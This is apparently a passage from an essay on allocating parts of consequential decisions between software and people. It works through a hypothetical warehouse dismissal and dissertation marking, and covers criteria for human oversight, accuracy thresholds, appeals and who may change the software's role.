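Suppose Amina's company is considering whether to dismiss her because her shift moves too few pallets. Koch and Wellbrock advise against using agents for dismissals, which is sensible for the final decision. But if the company keeps software out of the whole process, a manager can choose whom to investigate, and he may choose people he dislikes.

| Part | Harm from a mistake | Can the company undo it? | Would anyone notice? | Is accuracy the reason for a person? | Who does it |
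|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | High, for all staff | Partly | Rarely | No | Helen, the operations director, after consulting staff |
| Gathering evidence | High | Until the decision | Only if Amina sees it | Yes | Software collects figures, and Priya, head of personnel, collects accounts |
| Applying criteria | Moderate | Yes | Usually | Yes | Software flags any shift below target for three months |
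| Handling exceptions | High | Until the decision | Only if someone asks | Partly | Priya |
| Deciding | Very high | Rarely in full | Almost never | No | Helen, after meeting Amina |
| Explaining | High | Yes | Yes | No | Helen |
| Hearing appeals | Very high | Rarely | Rarely | No | George, who runs another site |
| Repairing harm | High | Partly | If Amina complains | Partly | Priya |

Software can apply the criteria here, although it couldn't for the dissertation. The target is a number, anyone can redo the sum, and a flag leads only to a conversation. The same rule applies to everyone, so Amina's manager, who can give evidence but doesn't decide, can't start proceedings out of spite or overlook a friend's bad figures.

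The figures don't include the hours Amina spent training new drivers. Following Li and Zhao, the company should ask in every flagged case how much time the supervisor spent on work the figures don't count. The rota may show this. If it doesn't, Priya asks Amina and the drivers. Amina sees all the evidence before she meets Helen.

The software doesn't recommend whether to dismiss Amina. Helen would find a recommendation hard to set aside, and if it were wrong, probably nobody would find out. Amina has also worked there long enough to expect that someone will consider what losing the job would mean to her. In some places the law requires further steps. If George upholds her appeal, Priya offers Amina her job back, pays her lost wages and corrects her reference. Priya also checks whether the target has counted against other supervisors who train new staff. Amina may not want to come back, so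 even a good remedy would be incomplete.

The strongest objection is that this leaves the most important step to a person, who judges less consistently than a formula. Kuncel and colleagues found that a formula predicted job performance better than experts did. Helen might meet two supervisors with identical records on the same day and keep the one she finds more likeable. The reasons for having a person decide don't justify choosing on that basis.

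After Helen has written down her decision and reasons, software could reduce the problem by showing her earlier cases with similar figures and how each one ended. If Amina's case is ending differently, Helen has to explain the difference or reconsider, and George can read her explanation. This only partly answers the objection, since Helen may have decided the earlier cases too, and a company that dismisses three people a year has few cases to compare. But letting software decide wouldn't remove favouritism either, because managers' choices affect the figures. A manager can lower Amina's numbers by giving her the inexperienced drivers every month.

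A company of ten people has no one like Priya or George. Its owner could do most of the human parts and pay an outside adviser to hear appeals, which most need someone who took no part in the original decision.

### When to change the allocation, and who may change it

A change in the software's measured accuracy is a reason to revisit only the parts of a decision that were given to a person for the sake of accuracy. If the history department's software became as good as the department's best examiners, Dr Marsh could read fewer dissertations, but Dr Lind would still have to explain the marks and Dr Novak would still hear appeals. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring that can compare a system's performance with thresholds set in advance. The department should set its threshold before it opens the hidden marks, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever the software achieved. When a supplier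 replaces the underlying model, the trial has to start again because the old figures came from a different system.

How often people overrule the software is also a warning sign. Koch and Wellbrock point out that a very high rate suggests a poor system or unclear rules. A very low rate may mean that people trust the software too much.

A new kind of mistake may require dividing the decision differently, even if average accuracy hasn't changed. Li and Zhao distinguish mistakes that call for a new threshold from mistakes that reveal a missing fact. If night shifts always miss the target because fewer lorries arrive, the company can lower the target, but no change to the target would have taken account of Amina's training work.

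A run of cases without surprises is less reassuring than it seems. Li and Zhao give the chance of seeing no new problem in *T* cases as (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the proportion of cases that would reveal one. After 100 dissertations without a new problem, *p* could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% level of confidence. Even this limit assumes that the cases are independent, next year's cases resemble this year's, and people report the problems they see.

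People's skills can change too. Tomašev and colleagues suggest sometimes giving people tasks that an AI could have done, so that they can still judge its work. For the history department, that would be a reason to keep some second readings even if those readings had stopped catching mistakes.

Tomašev and colleagues also want systems to reassign work partway through if an agent performs badly. That makes sense for many computing tasks, but reassigning marking partway through would hold students in the same year to different standards, so a department should normally make changes between years. If it finds a serious fault during marking, it should stop using the software and have people redo any marking the fault could have affected.

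It should be easier to take work back from software than to give it more. Any of the named people should be able to suspend the software immediately. Giving it another part of the work should require test results and the agreement of people who don't benefit from the savings. Koch and Wellbrock let management decide whether to expand the software's role, in consultation with employee representatives where that applies. For dismissals this seems too weak, because management gets the savings while staff bear the risk.

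But if staff or students could veto any change, they might block software that is fairer than the managers or markers it would replace. One compromise is to give their representatives a veto over the parts of a decision that a person should make for reasons other than accuracy. For the other parts, the representatives could see the test results and insist on an independent second test. The supplier should have no say in either case. If a supplier's update made the software's proposed marks take effect automatically unless someone objected, it would change who decides, so Professor Grant should have to approve the update before the department installs it.
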